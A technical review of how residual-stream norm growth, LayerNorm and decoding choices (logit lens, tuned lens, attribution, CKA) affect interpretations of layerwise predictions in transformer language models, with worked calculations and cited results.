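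z_t = Σ_i (u_t · c_i) / σ(h_L) + w_t·β

and each term of the sum is one piece's contribution. The contributions add up exactly because they all have the same divisor, the final state's scale, which the method freezes at its value in the actual run. Adding up the terms through layer l gives the fixed-scale decoding of h_l, without the bias.

The shared divisor makes early contributions look small next to late ones. If GPT2-XL's updates grow in step with its stream, an update at layer 41 is about 4.9 times as long as one at layer 5. If both are at the same angle to u_t, the later one contributes about 4.9 times as much to the final logit. This difference is real, but it isn't evidence that the later update is better aligned with u_t. Dividing each contribution by the length of its update removes the difference. Attribution also misses the effect an early update has by changing the input to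 later layers, so an update with a small direct contribution can still have a large influence on the output.

Freezing the scale also introduces an error, because removing a piece would change the scale. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, compare attribution with the direct effect, which is how much the logit changes when they subtract the piece c from the final state and recompute the normalization. From the two definitions,

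direct effect − attribution = u_t·(h_L − c) × [1/σ(h_L) − 1/σ(h_L − c)]

The factor u_t·(h_L − c) comes entirely from the other pieces, so a piece that contributes almost nothing itself can still have a large direct effect by changing the scale.

Suppose the final state consists of a part of length 3 that favours token A over B and a perpendicular part of length 4 that favours neither. If the logit gap is 3, attribution assigns all of it to the first part and nothing to the second. But removing the second part would reduce the total length from 5 to 3 and raise the gap to 5, so the second part's direct effect on the gap is −2. Entropy neurons lower confidence in this way. Attribution can also make the opposite error, assigning half the gap to a part that makes up half the final state and points in exactly the same direction, even though removing that part would leave the gap unchanged.

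Baroni and colleagues compared the two quantities for every attention head in GPT-2 small, on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. The average error was 49 percent of the average size of the direct effect, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 30 to 66 percent. These figures are for the raw logit of the correct token. An error that shifts every token's logit equally doesn't affect the probabilities, so the error in logit differences between tokens could be quite different.

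### GPT-2 with the normalization removed

Baroni and colleagues also built versions of GPT-2 in which this error can't occur. They replaced the scale in each LayerNorm with a constant, the average scale over many tokens, and kept the centring, gain and bias. Each LayerNorm's output is then a linear function of the state plus a constant.

Replacing every LayerNorm at once damaged the model irreparably, so they replaced one at a time and trained the model further after each step. They started with the LayerNorms before the feed-forward sublayers, then replaced those before attention, and finally the one at the end of the model. They also penalized differences in scale between token positions, which made training more stable. The procedure took from 300 training steps for the small model to 800 for GPT-2 XL.

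Removing normalization made predictions only slightly worse. The table gives the cross-entropy loss (lower is better) on held-out text from OpenWebText, the dataset used for the extra training. The control models had the same amount of extra training but kept their normalization. The last column compares each normalization-free model with the best of the three versions on a filtered part of the Pile, a different collection of text.

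| GPT-2 size | Original | Control | Normalization-free | Extra loss on the filtered Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.086 |
| Medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.096 |
| Large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.081 |
| XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

Longer training didn't close the gap to the controls. On the unfiltered Pile, the normalization-free XL model had a mean loss of 130, compared with 2.44 for the original, although the median rose only from 1.01 to 1.09. Baroni and colleagues attribute this to extreme overconfidence on a few sequences. The filter removes sequences with tokens that never occur in OpenWebText, such as control characters. Perhaps these tokens produce states with unusually large norms, and dividing by a constant leaves the logits unusually large too.

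In the normalization-free version of GPT-2 small, the attribution error was exactly zero, as the algebra requires. In the control it was 58 percent, so the extra training alone doesn't explain the improvement. But attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of copying a state from one prompt into another, was no more accurate without normalization, so most of its error must come from other nonlinear parts of the model.

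These models also remove the difference between own-scale and fixed-scale decoding. Their final step divides every state by the same constant, so applying it to an early state is fixed-scale decoding. When an early state's logits are close together because the state is short, the model would make the same uncertain prediction if the later layers added nothing. Ordinary GPT-2 would not, because its final LayerNorm would rescale the state.

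The normalization-free models aren't direct substitutes for the originals, though, because their norms differ. In GPT-2 medium with normalization, the norm of the first token's state jumps from about 500 to 3,600 at layer 3. Without normalization, it stays between about 300 and 500 throughout. The training penalty encourages this change, but the change also appeared in runs without the penalty.

The normalization-free medium model is also more confident than the original. The average entropy of its predictions is 2.53, compared with 2.86 for the original, and its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, is 0.034. (The paper lists 0.0019 for the original, but the confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020 suggests this should be 0.019.) The normalization-free model may be more confident partly because its entropy neurons no longer work. Fixing the three strongest at their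 average activation raised the loss in the original model but had no effect in the normalization-free one.

### Normalizing each component separately

Some researchers decode a sublayer's output by itself and divide it by its own scale instead of the final state's. *TriLens* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) does this to detect false answers. At every layer, it applies the final normalization and the unembedding to the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream, and records the entropy of each distribution. A small classifier then predicts from these entropies whether the answer is false.

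Normalizing and decoding a small component by itself hides how little it contributes. Suppose the stream has length 100 and a sublayer adds a perpendicular update of length 1, which turns the stream by about half a degree. Normalizing the update separately makes it as long as a normalized full state. If it then gives one token a logit lead of 5 over another, that token's decoded probability between the two is 0.993. At the scale of the full state, the same update adds only 0.05 to the logit gap, which raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.512. An update ten times as long in the same direction would decode identically by itself, although it would contribute about ten times as much.

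The separate readings don't add up to the reading of the whole state, since each has its own divisor. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that these separate readings aren't next-token predictions, and describe them as "readout preferences of an isolated write".

This may not matter for detecting false answers. The classifier did better than an earlier detector on all 12 combinations of model and dataset, and adding either sublayer's entropy to the stream's improved the results every time. But a researcher can't use the entropies to identify which sublayer caused an error, because a very confident reading may come from an update that barely affects the output.

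A similar problem arises with gradients. In *Backward Lens*, Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024) decoded the gradients from single training steps that taught a model a new answer. In one example, they trained GPT-2 medium to complete "Lionel Messi plays for" with "Paris". The longest gradient vectors in the layer they examined decoded to "Paris", while the shortest decoded to a comma, "the" and "and", the same tokens that a vector of zeros decodes to.

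LayerNorm normally removes differences in length, but these vectors are short enough for the constant ε to affect the result. With 1,024 coordinates and ε at 0.00001, a vector of length 1.2 is normalized to over 99 percent of the length it would have if ε were zero. The figure falls to about 31 percent for a vector of length 0.033 and about 1 percent for one of length 0.001. For the shortest vectors, the output is almost entirely LayerNorm's bias, which raises the scores of common words.

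Katz and colleagues report that normalizing the gradient vectors before applying the logit lens makes the target token more prominent. Normalizing reveals the direction of short vectors, but training on those vectors would hardly change the weights. In their plots without normalization, they colour each decoded token by the length of its vector so readers can see which tokens matter. The same colouring could be used in plots of sublayer outputs.

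### Normalizing twice, or with the wrong gain

Common software for running language models returns a list of hidden states, one per layer. The last entry has often already gone through the final normalization. Code that applies this normalization to every entry normalizes the last one twice.

Applying RMSNorm a second time effectively squares each gain and rescales the result, which changes the output unless all gains are equal. In the earlier example, the state is (3, 1, 1, 1), the gains are (1, 4, 1, 1), and the logits for tokens A and B are the first and second coordinates after normalization. Normalizing once gives B a probability of 0.64. Normalizing twice gives logits of about 1.15 for A and 6.16 for B, which raises B's probability to 0.99. With the state (5, 1, 1, 1), the error also changes the ranking, putting B first instead of A.

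Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, found this error in an earlier version of their work. They study cases where the right answer is decodable at intermediate layers but the model gives a wrong one. To check the corrected code, they decoded the last state for 50 questions per model and compared the top token with the model's actual choice. Across eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, the two agreed in 96 to 100 percent of cases, up from 16 to 88 percent with the double normalization.

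A less strict check, such as correlating the logits, could easily have missed the problem. In Qwen2.5-3B, the model with 16 percent agreement, the logits from the doubly normalized state still had a correlation of 0.956 with the real ones. Correlation over a whole vocabulary depends mostly on the thousands of unlikely tokens, so it can stay high even when the top few are wrong.

The correction changed one of the paper's conclusions. Ruscio and Thompson tested whether a model picks the right first token if they strengthen the final state's component along that token's output direction. The earlier version reported that this almost never worked in Qwen2.5-3B. In the revised version, it worked for 90.7 percent of failures, about as often as in the other models. They therefore withdrew their division of models into those limited by weak support for the answer and those limited by a strong competitor.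 The revision also changed the prompts and the selection of questions, so they don't attribute the whole difference to the normalization error.

The intermediate readings didn't have this error, since those states had not been through the final normalization. In a plot across layers, double normalization would create a false change at the last layer, where researchers look for late alignment. Decoding the last state and comparing the result with the model's real output catches the mistake, though rounding can leave small differences. In additional tests on Qwen3 models, the largest logit error was 0.06 to 0.12, and the top token differed only where the model's own logits were exactly tied.

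The same check catches errors in handling Gemma-2's gains, which are stored as offsets from 1. If the code multiplies by the offset without adding 1, a coordinate with a gain of 1 becomes zero, and one with a gain of 0.5 changes sign. The largest gains barely change, so their coordinates dominate even more than they should. Hollowell loaded the original weights without folding and had to add the 1 explicitly.

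### Models that normalize after each addition

In a post-normalization model such as the chess network Leela, the stream's norm can't build up from layer to layer. Each of Leela's 15 layers has two sublayers, and after each one the model computes

h_new = LayerNorm(α h + u)

where u is the sublayer's output and α is about 2.34. With every later u set to zero, the adapted lens in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* recomputes each later mean and scale from the shortened computation instead of reusing those from the full run. That makes it a form of own-scale decoding. The factor α then has no effect, because LayerNorm cancels it.

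The method keeps the remaining gains, so an early state goes through many more of them than a late one. Leela applies all of these gains itself, but in a pre-normalization model, applying extra gains would be a mistake like double normalization. The method removes the later biases, but keeping them would change the share of chess puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

Leela's predictions still improve sharply near the end. In a tournament between players using moves decoded from different layers, the rating rises only from 993 to 1,082 between layers 5 and 10, then reaches 2,268 at the output. The ranking of possible moves is almost unrelated to the final ranking until the last few layers, while entropy stays roughly constant. A growing stream norm can't explain the late improvement in this network, but later updates can still outweigh earlier content when the total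 length is fixed. The result also comes from a single chess model.

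## How much late similarity follows from norm growth alone

If the residual stream's norm grows by 4.5 percent per layer, late states can resemble the final state far more than early states do, even when no layer's update is directed toward the output, because the late layers contribute most of the final state. But growth alone doesn't produce a sharp late rise in the state's cosine with a fixed token direction, which requires the updates to point more toward the token. A simple model gives both results, and measurements of real updates show where its assumptions fail.

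### Similarity to the final state

The orthogonal-update model is an original calculation for comparison, not a published finding about trained networks. It assumes that the norm grows by the same factor g at every layer, and that each update is at right angles to the current state and to all earlier ones. (Right angles to the current state alone would not be enough, because an update could still point toward an older state.) The updates after layer l then add nothing to the inner product of h_l with the final state, so

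h_l · h_L = ‖h_l‖²

Dividing by both norms gives the cosine:

cos(h_l, h_L) = ‖h_l‖ / ‖h_L‖ = g^(−(L−l))

With g = 1.045, the cosine is 0.20 at 36 layers before the end, 0.35 at 24 and 0.64 at 10. It rises by 0.14 from 36 to 24 layers before the end, but by 0.36 over the last ten layers. The last n layers account for a fraction 1 − g^(−2n) of the final squared norm, or about 76 percent for the last 16 layers.

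On a plot, this would look like late alignment, even though the model's assumptions don't involve the output. If a researcher compared all states with layer 30 instead, the cosine would peak at layer 30 and fall to 0.64 at both layer 20 and layer 40. Researchers can therefore easily check whether the last layer is special by repeating the comparison with a middle layer as the target.

The late timing depends on exponential growth. If all updates had the same length and the stream started near zero, its norm would grow as √l and the cosine would be √(l/L), which rises mostly in the early layers. The table compares the two cases in a 48-layer network.

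| Layer | Cosine with final state, 4.5 percent growth | Cosine with final state, constant-length updates |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 24 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| 38 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| 47 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

*ShortGPT* (2024) uses the square-root growth of the residual-stream norm in untrained models to explain why a deep layer's input and output are so similar. Under that growth, the cosine between neighbouring states approaches 1 with depth, but with proportional updates it stays at 0.957.

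### Alignment with a fixed token

Let w be a vector of length 1 along a token's unembedding row, with the gain and centring folded in. Suppose that every update has the same small cosine q with w, and that the embedding h_0 has norm 1 and no component along w. The update that follows layer k has length g^k √(g² − 1), so it adds q times that length along w. Adding up these contributions and dividing by the norm g^l gives

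cos(h_l, w) ≈ q √((g + 1)/(g − 1)) (1 − g^(−l))

For g = 1.045, the square root is 6.74. If q is 0.02, the state's cosine with the token is 0.048 after 10 layers, 0.088 after 24 and 0.119 after 48, and it approaches 0.135 as depth increases. The first ten of the 48 layers add about five times as much to this cosine as the last ten. Under constant growth, the cosine with a fixed token therefore rises mostly in the early layers, unlike the cosine with the final state, which rises mostly in the late ones.

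The formula is an approximation for small q. Once the state has a component along w, an update that also points slightly toward w isn't exactly at right angles to the state, unless the rest of the update compensates. At q = 0.02, the resulting cosine between update and state is below 0.003, too small to matter. Near q = 0.15, the predicted limit reaches 1 and the approximation is no longer reliable.

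A sharp late rise requires a change in the updates. For the cosine to rise from 0.11 at layer 38 to 0.5 at layer 48, the last ten updates would need an average cosine of about 0.18 with the token, nine times the earlier average. Longer updates at the old angle wouldn't help. A final update as long as the state, with a cosine of 0.02 with the token, would lower the state's cosine from about 0.12 to 0.10. Late layers could also raise the cosine by cancelling a large unrelated component, as some do with massive activations, but such updates point against the stream, and none are allowed in the model.

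The result applies to a token chosen in advance. Many studies instead track the model's top token at the final layer, which favours tokens that the long, late updates happen to point toward. With random updates, the expected cosine at layer l would be the final cosine times g^(−(L−l)), so it would rise late through selection alone. This effect is small, though. If the token directions were also random, the best-aligned of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would have a final cosine of only about 0.11 in a stream of 1,600 coordinates, so selection alone can't explain a much higher value.

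### One norm curve, many amounts of turning

The model infers turning from growth, but the two can vary independently. Write u_∥ for the part of an update along the current state and u_⊥ for the part at right angles, both as fractions of the state's length. The growth factor and the turning angle θ are then

g² = (1 + u_∥)² + u_⊥²

tan θ = u_⊥ / (1 + u_∥)

The four cases in the next table all have a growth factor of 1.045, so they have the same norm curve. The last column assumes that every layer turns the state in a new direction.

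| Part along the state | Part at right angles | Turn per layer | Cosine between states 24 layers apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 0 | 0° | 1 |
| 3.8% | 12% | 7° | 0.85 |
| 0 | 30% | 17° | 0.35 |
| −5% | 44% | 25° | 0.10 |

*Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (2024) also measures the straightness of the residual stream's path separately from its exponential norm growth. Its line-shape score sets every update to length 1, then divides the number of layers by the distance from start to end. The score is 1 for a straight path and would be √48, or about 6.9, for 48 orthogonal updates.

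GPT2-XL belongs between the first and third rows because its sublayer outputs are too short for orthogonal updates to explain its norm growth. Its updates therefore turn the state by less than 17 degrees per layer on average. If the turns are in new directions, the orthogonal-update model underestimates how similar GPT2-XL's early states are to its final state.

Pythia-410m, a 24-layer model, behaves quite differently. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) measured the angle between each token's states at neighbouring layers. They found that 99.6 percent of tokens resembled an idealized path that turns by 0.45 radians, or 26 degrees, at each middle layer. The remaining tokens, mostly the first tokens of documents, barely turned in those layers.

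If each layer turned the state by 26 degrees with an orthogonal update, its norm would grow by 11 percent per layer, yet Liu and colleagues report little change in norm across the middle layers. To turn the state this far without lengthening it, an update must be about 45 percent as long as the state and have a cosine of −0.22 with it. Ten such turns in new directions would reduce the cosine between the first and last states to 0.35 without any norm growth. Similarity to the final state can therefore rise late even when the norm stays flat, so the norm curve is a poor substitute for measuring angles.

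The first and last layers of Pythia-410m each turned the state by nearly a right angle. A turn that large at the last layer would leave most earlier states with a low cosine similarity to the final state, whatever the middle layers did. But the angle measured at the last layer could be misleading if the stored final state had already gone through the final normalization.

### Parallel and perpendicular parts in real models

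He, Zhang and Yan (2026), in *Disentangling Representation Evolution in Transformers through Directional Decomposition*, split updates into the same two parts. In the attention outputs of Qwen3-0.6B, the part along the incoming state averaged about 25 percent of the output's length. Removing it left 95 percent of the length, because perpendicular lengths combine by the Pythagorean theorem. These outputs are mostly perpendicular to the state, but their average absolute cosine of 0.25 is about ten times what random directions would give in 1,024 dimensions.

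He et al. then removed either the parallel or the perpendicular part at every layer. In Qwen3-1.7B, removing the parallel part of the attention outputs lowered average accuracy on seven tasks from 61.6 to 59.2 percent, while removing the perpendicular part raised perplexity by tens of thousands. For feed-forward outputs in Qwen3-0.6B, removing the parallel part raised the loss by 0.12, and removing the perpendicular part raised it by 16.

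Pre-normalization explains much of this asymmetry. Each sublayer and the unembedding read a normalized state, so the parallel part of an update can affect the prediction only by changing how far later updates turn the state. Without its perpendicular part, a feed-forward sublayer can only stretch or shrink the stream, so it can contribute very little.

Models can also train without the parallel part. When He and colleagues removed it from attention throughout the training of a 2.7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on six tasks rose by 0.7 points. In *Revisiting Residual Connections* (Oh, Cho and colleagues, 2025), a vision transformer that added only the perpendicular part of every update reached 75.5 percent accuracy on the ImageNet image-classification test, against 71.1 percent for the ordinary version. In a smaller ordinary vision transformer, the cosine between the stream and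 the sublayer outputs fell during training and often became negative. The modified networks come closest to the orthogonal-update model, although their updates are perpendicular only to the current state, not to all earlier ones.

Yoo (2026), in *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models*, reports a split that is easy to confuse with this one. Yoo fits a map that predicts a token's next state from its current state alone, and finds that the predicted and actual updates have a cosine near 1. Yoo's "dominant" direction is that of the fitted update, not the state, so the result doesn't show whether updates are parallel to the stream.

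### Update size by depth

The orthogonal-update model also assumes that updates keep the same length relative to the stream. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) tested this in Llama 3.1 70B on ten school-level maths problems. The relative length was fairly steady in the first half of the network, dropped sharply near the middle (especially for attention), and rose again in the last few layers.

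The direction of the updates changed at about the same depth. Their cosine with the state was near zero at the first layer, mostly positive for a while, tended to be negative for the rest of the first half, and was positive from the middle on. Csordás and colleagues interpret negative values as erasing features and positive values as strengthening them. They acknowledge that features may overlap instead of being orthogonal, and that the cosine doesn't capture new features that a layer writes while it erases or strengthens old ones.

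These results imply that the state's direction changes unevenly across layers. Long updates that partly oppose the stream turn it a lot but add little length, while shorter updates along the stream mainly lengthen it. Llama 3.1 70B's stream therefore probably turns more per layer in the first half than the norm curve implies, and less in most of the second half. The long updates at the end can still produce a late jump in similarity to the final state. For example, a last update as long as the stream and at right angles to it would lower every earlier state's cosine with the final state by 29 percent.

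Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, repeated the cosine measurement on twelve models from the Qwen2.5 family or derived from it, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. With one exception, the cosine turned positive between 56 and 75 percent of the way through the layers. The logit lens began to agree with the output later, when its top five tokens first overlapped with the model's by more than 30 percent, at 86 to 97 percent of the depth. These models use RMSNorm, so the parallel part of an update can't change the logit lens's reading. The improvement must come from the perpendicular parts, which the change of sign doesn't measure.

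### Similarity across the whole network

Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) provide the closest published counterpart to the orthogonal-update model in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*. They averaged each layer's states over the tokens in each of 10,000 passages, then compared layers using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two sets of states vary across texts and ignores rotations and uniform rescaling. For orthogonal updates of equal size, the CKA between an earlier layer i and a later layer j is i/j, the square of the cosine √(i/j) derived above.

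They combine the comparisons into an effective depth, which is 1 if all layers have equivalent states and L if the states are unrelated. Orthogonal updates of equal size give 2L/(L + 1), which is always below 2, so even a network whose layers all write something new scores very low. Models with random weights scored in the same low range as trained ones, which is further evidence that a low score results mostly from adding each layer's update to the residual stream.

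Fifteen of the sixteen models had effective depths 21 to 44 percent below the orthogonal reference. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, had an effective depth of 1.47, compared with a reference of 1.94. The exception, Gemma 3 12B, also fell below the reference once Gahtan and colleagues normalized each token's state before averaging. When they adjusted the reference to use the measured update sizes, all sixteen models fell below it. They attribute the gap mainly to correlated updates. But a reference that included both the sizes and the average similarity of the updates predicted states even more similar than the models' actual states.

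CKA can't establish that real states turn less than orthogonal updates would make them, because it doesn't change when the whole set of states is rotated or uniformly rescaled. Suppose a layer rotates a copy of every state by 90 degrees in the same way and adds it to the original. Each new state is √2 times as long as the old one and has a cosine of 0.71 with it, as with any orthogonal update of that length. But the layer has only rotated and rescaled the whole set, so the CKA is 1, whereas the orthogonal reference gives 0.5. The logit lens could fail completely after such a rotation. The same property of CKA may reconcile the correlated updates in this study with Liu and colleagues' finding that the directions of neighbouring updates in Pythia-410m are only weakly correlated.

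Direct comparisons of direction give mixed results. *OrthoRank* (2025) reports that in Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B the cosine between a token's states falls as the layers get farther apart, and is low between early and final layers. The first token is again an exception, since its state hardly turns once its massive activations appear. *DepthBench* (2026), however, finds that angles between layers are generally small under ordinary pre-normalization and four other designs. *Tracing Representation Progression* (2024) found a few samples with a negative cosine between shallow and last-layer states. Orthogonal updates can't produce a negative cosine, so in those cases the later layers' updates must have had a component pointing opposite to the early state.

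### Nearly linear layers

Another result that can seem to show that layers hardly change the state comes from Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*. They collected the states before and after a layer in two matrices, X and Y, centred them and scaled each to a total norm of 1. The linearity score measures how well the best matrix A predicts one from the other:

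score = 1 − min_A ‖XA − Y‖²

Across several families of language models, the scores were typically about 0.99 out of 1. The scores fell significantly when Razzhigaev and colleagues subtracted the incoming state and tried to predict only the update. They attribute the high scores partly to the updates being small.

The residual connection alone can produce a high score. If no linear map could predict any of the update, and the update were uncorrelated with the state, copying the old state would still give a score of 1/(1 + r²), where r is the length of the update relative to the state. The score would be 0.92 for 30 percent updates, the size needed for 4.5 percent norm growth when updates are orthogonal to the state, and 0.99 for 10 percent updates. With 30 percent updates, a score of 0.99 would mean that the linear map predicts about 88 percent of the update's variance. A few tokens with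 massive activations could also push the score toward 1, because they account for most of the norm in both matrices.

Linear fits that leave out the residual connection vary widely in accuracy. Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, found the best linear map for each feed-forward sublayer in three small models. In GPT-2 small, this map explained 99.6 percent of the output variance at one layer and 22 percent at another. Pythia-160m has the same width, depth and activation function, but its pattern across layers was very different. Even a high percentage can overstate how linear a layer is, because coordinates with high variance count for more in the total. In one early layer of GPT-2 small, a single output coordinate had about 100 times the median variance.

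Linear maps that fit single layers well also tend to work poorly when applied in sequence over many layers. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) replaced the last block of Mistral 7B with a linear map, which raised perplexity by only 1.71. Replacing five blocks in sequence raised it by 151, because each replacement changed the inputs the next fit relied on.

High linearity does not mean that the state keeps its direction. A rotation is linear, so a layer could turn every state by 90 degrees and still have a linearity score of 1. The two properties can also move in opposite directions. When Razzhigaev and colleagues trained a model with a penalty that pushed neighbouring states toward the same direction, its layers became less linear.

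### How far back later layers depend

Under the orthogonal-update model, old content fades at a fixed rate, but a small component can still matter to later layers. Experiments on GPT2-XL tested whether it does by giving each sublayer a truncated stream containing only recent outputs. The effective layer horizon is the smallest number of recent layers whose outputs are enough to keep the model's behaviour essentially unchanged.

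The loss rose from its normal value of 3.14 to nearly 9 with very short horizons. It fell most steeply as the horizon increased from 10 to 25, and approached the normal value beyond that. In the orthogonal-update model, the last 10 layers contribute 59 percent of the squared norm and the last 25 contribute 89 percent, so the importance of old outputs seems to fade roughly as their share of the stream shrinks. This comparison is approximate because one description of the experiment counts sublayers instead of layers. GPT-2 small was apparently too shallow to show a clear horizon.

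The test also favours long horizons because truncation affects fewer layers as the horizon grows. In a 48-layer model, a horizon of 25 leaves the first 25 layers untouched, so the loss would recover partly for that reason. Applying every horizon only to the layers after a fixed depth would remove this problem but would ignore the earlier layers. Truncation may also delete constant components, such as the first token's large values, which could cause some of the extra loss.

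Csordás and colleagues skipped single layers of Llama 3.1 70B and measured how much the updates of later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on later updates, although second-half layers mattered about as much as earlier ones for the current prediction. These late layers therefore seem to rely mainly on content from the first half. Their updates are also small relative to the stream, so removing one hardly changes the direction of the next layer's input.

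## Tests that hold scale fixed, and what they show

Tests that remove overall scale still find that states become easier to decode with depth. In GPT-2 small, the improvement from the first layer to the last is about a sixth smaller with a decoder trained separately for each layer than with the logit lens. Over the last two layers, it is less than half as large, so part of the logit lens's late improvement comes from its decoder rather than from the state. Most of these tests don't separate the effect of direction from the effects of offsets, outlier coordinates and the gain.

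### Token energy

A state's cosines with the unembedding rows don't depend on its length. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) built a measure from these cosines to test whether Llama 2 works in English internally when it handles other languages. In one task, the prompt gives four French, German or Russian words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth word without one. Each answer is a single Chinese token with a single-token English equivalent, so the logit lens can track both through the layers.

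The measure, token energy, is E in

E(h)² = (average of cos²(h, w_t) over all tokens t) / (average of cos²(w_s, w_t) over all pairs of tokens)

where w_t is the row for token t. An energy of 100 percent means that the state is as close to the token directions as a typical token's own row is. Because the cosines are squared, a state that points away from a token counts as much as one that points toward it.

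In Llama 2 70B, which has 80 layers, the translation task gave three phases:

| Layers | Entropy of the logit lens | Token energy | More likely version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 bits | About 20% | Neither |
| 41–70 | 1 to 2 bits | About 20% | English |
| 71–80 | Low | Rises to about 30% | Chinese |

A uniform distribution over the 32,000-token vocabulary has an entropy of about 15 bits, so the first half of the network gives almost no prediction.

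The fall in entropy also comes from direction, because the logit lens divides each state by its own scale. Token energy stays flat because a confident prediction needs only slight alignment with one token, which hardly affects an average over 32,000 tokens. The normalized states have a length of about 90, and the token rows average 1.52. If the gain is 1 and every other logit is zero, a cosine of 0.09 with one token gives that token a probability of 90 percent.

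After layer 70, squared energy rises from 0.04 to 0.09, so the average squared cosine more than doubles. Overall norm can't cause this because it cancels in every cosine. Norm growth can speed up the change by letting new updates outweigh old content, but only if the new updates lie closer to the token directions. If the norm grew by 4.5 percent per layer with orthogonal updates, and old and new content didn't overlap in the token directions, the last ten updates would need an average energy of about 35 percent to produce this rise. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the late layers discard information the next token doesn't require. Adding content along the token directions would also raise the energy.

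Outlier coordinates could also explain the rise in energy. A large coordinate unrelated to the tokens lowers all the cosines, so cancelling it raises the energy without adding information about the next word. The smaller Llama 2 models cancel massive activations in their last layers. Wendler and colleagues measured the energy at the last position of each prompt, where massive activations are less likely, but smaller outliers occur at many positions.

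The cosines also depend on whether the gain multiplies the state or the token rows, so a few coordinates with large gains could shift the energy.

The level of 20 percent before layer 70 is also hard to interpret without a random baseline, so the change after that layer is more informative. A random state would score close to 100 percent if the token rows were spread evenly over all directions, but it would score about 20 percent, the same as the early and middle layers, if the rows had a root-mean-square cosine of 0.055 with each other.

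English rose before Chinese in the translation task in all three sizes of Llama 2, and Wendler and colleagues report initial evidence that Mistral-7B behaves the same way. Their energy analysis focuses on the 70B model and the translation task, so the late energy rise has narrower support than the detour through English.

### A decoder trained for each layer

Cosines can't show how much a better decoder would recover. The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues tests this by fitting an affine map (a matrix and an offset) for each layer and applying it before the model's own final steps:

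TunedLens_l(h_l) = W_U Norm(A_l h_l + b_l)

The matrix A_l can rescale, stretch, mix and rotate the coordinates, and the vector b_l adds the same offset to every state. Training starts from the logit lens, with A_l as the identity matrix and b_l at zero. It reduces the KL divergence between the lens's distribution and the model's final output over 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, while the model's weights stay fixed. Because the target is the model's output and not the true next token, training does little to make the map learn information that the model lacks.

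The tuned lens doesn't cancel length as fully as the logit lens does. Making h_l ten times as long has the same effect as making b_l a tenth as long, so the offset affects short states more. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, gives a formula for the tuned lens that omits the final normalization. Without that step, the logits depend on length even more.

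In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) compared the two lenses on GPT-2 small, using 204,800 tokens of Wikipedia text. The table shows how often each lens ranked the true next token first. Layer numbers start at 0, so layer 11 is the last.

| State after | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Layer 0 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| Layer 4 | 5.9% | 12.6% |
| Layer 6 | 10.8% | 19.0% |
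| Layer 8 | 22.7% | 29.7% |
| Layer 9 | 29.5% | 34.9% |
| Layer 10 | 34.4% | 37.3% |
| Layer 11 | 39.0% | 39.0% |

Between layers 0 and 11, accuracy rises by 36 points under the logit lens and by 30 under the tuned lens, so correcting the decoder removes part of the early gap but leaves most of the rise. The correction affects the timing of the rise more than its size. After layer 9, accuracy rises another 9.5 points under the logit lens but only 4.1 under the tuned lens, so much of what looks like alignment in this model's last two layers was already readable earlier. Accuracy under the tuned lens rises fastest from layer 7 to layer 9, by about 5 points per layer.

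The remaining rise has at least two possible causes. Later layers may compute new information, or they may take information that no affine map could read and put it in a form that one can. Later layers also lose some correct answers. Under the tuned lens, about 47 percent of the tokens ranked first at some depth, compared with 39 percent at the final depth. Part of that difference is luck, since each token could rank first at any of 13 depths.

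A trained decoder can also rely on features that the model ignores. To check for this, Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions that most affect the tuned lens's output. They replaced each state's component along one of these directions with its average and ran the remaining layers as usual. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens had a rank correlation of 0.89 with its influence on the model's output. They found no direction that influenced the lens but not the model. This makes the tuned lens's earlier predictions more credible, though the model may also use the same directions for other purposes.

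Results on other models are more mixed. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) replaced the logit lens with tuned lenses when analyzing how its measurements change with depth, and found no sign that the choice mattered much. That check used 100 test prompts and a single training run per lens. In vision-language models, *LatentLens* (2026) found that the tuned lens raised the share of interpretable readings from image tokens by 1.8 points in one model and lowered it in three others. In one of those three, the share rose in early layers but fell by 31 to 44 points at layers 24 to 31. *LatentLens* trained its tuned lenses on about 1.15 million image tokens, far fewer than the 65 million text tokens in the original recipe, which may partly explain the declines.

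*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) trained tuned lenses on 100 million tokens. The lenses made answers readable at earlier layers, but a gap remained between linear decoding and more flexible nonlinear methods. For geography questions, the score rose from 0.260 to 0.698 at layer 22 of a Gemma model and from 0.002 to 0.576 at the final layer of a Qwen model. The Qwen increase is suspicious because, if that state really comes after the last layer, the logit lens should reproduce the model's output and a tuned lens should have nothing to correct. Double normalization could produce this difference, since a tuned lens could learn to undo it.

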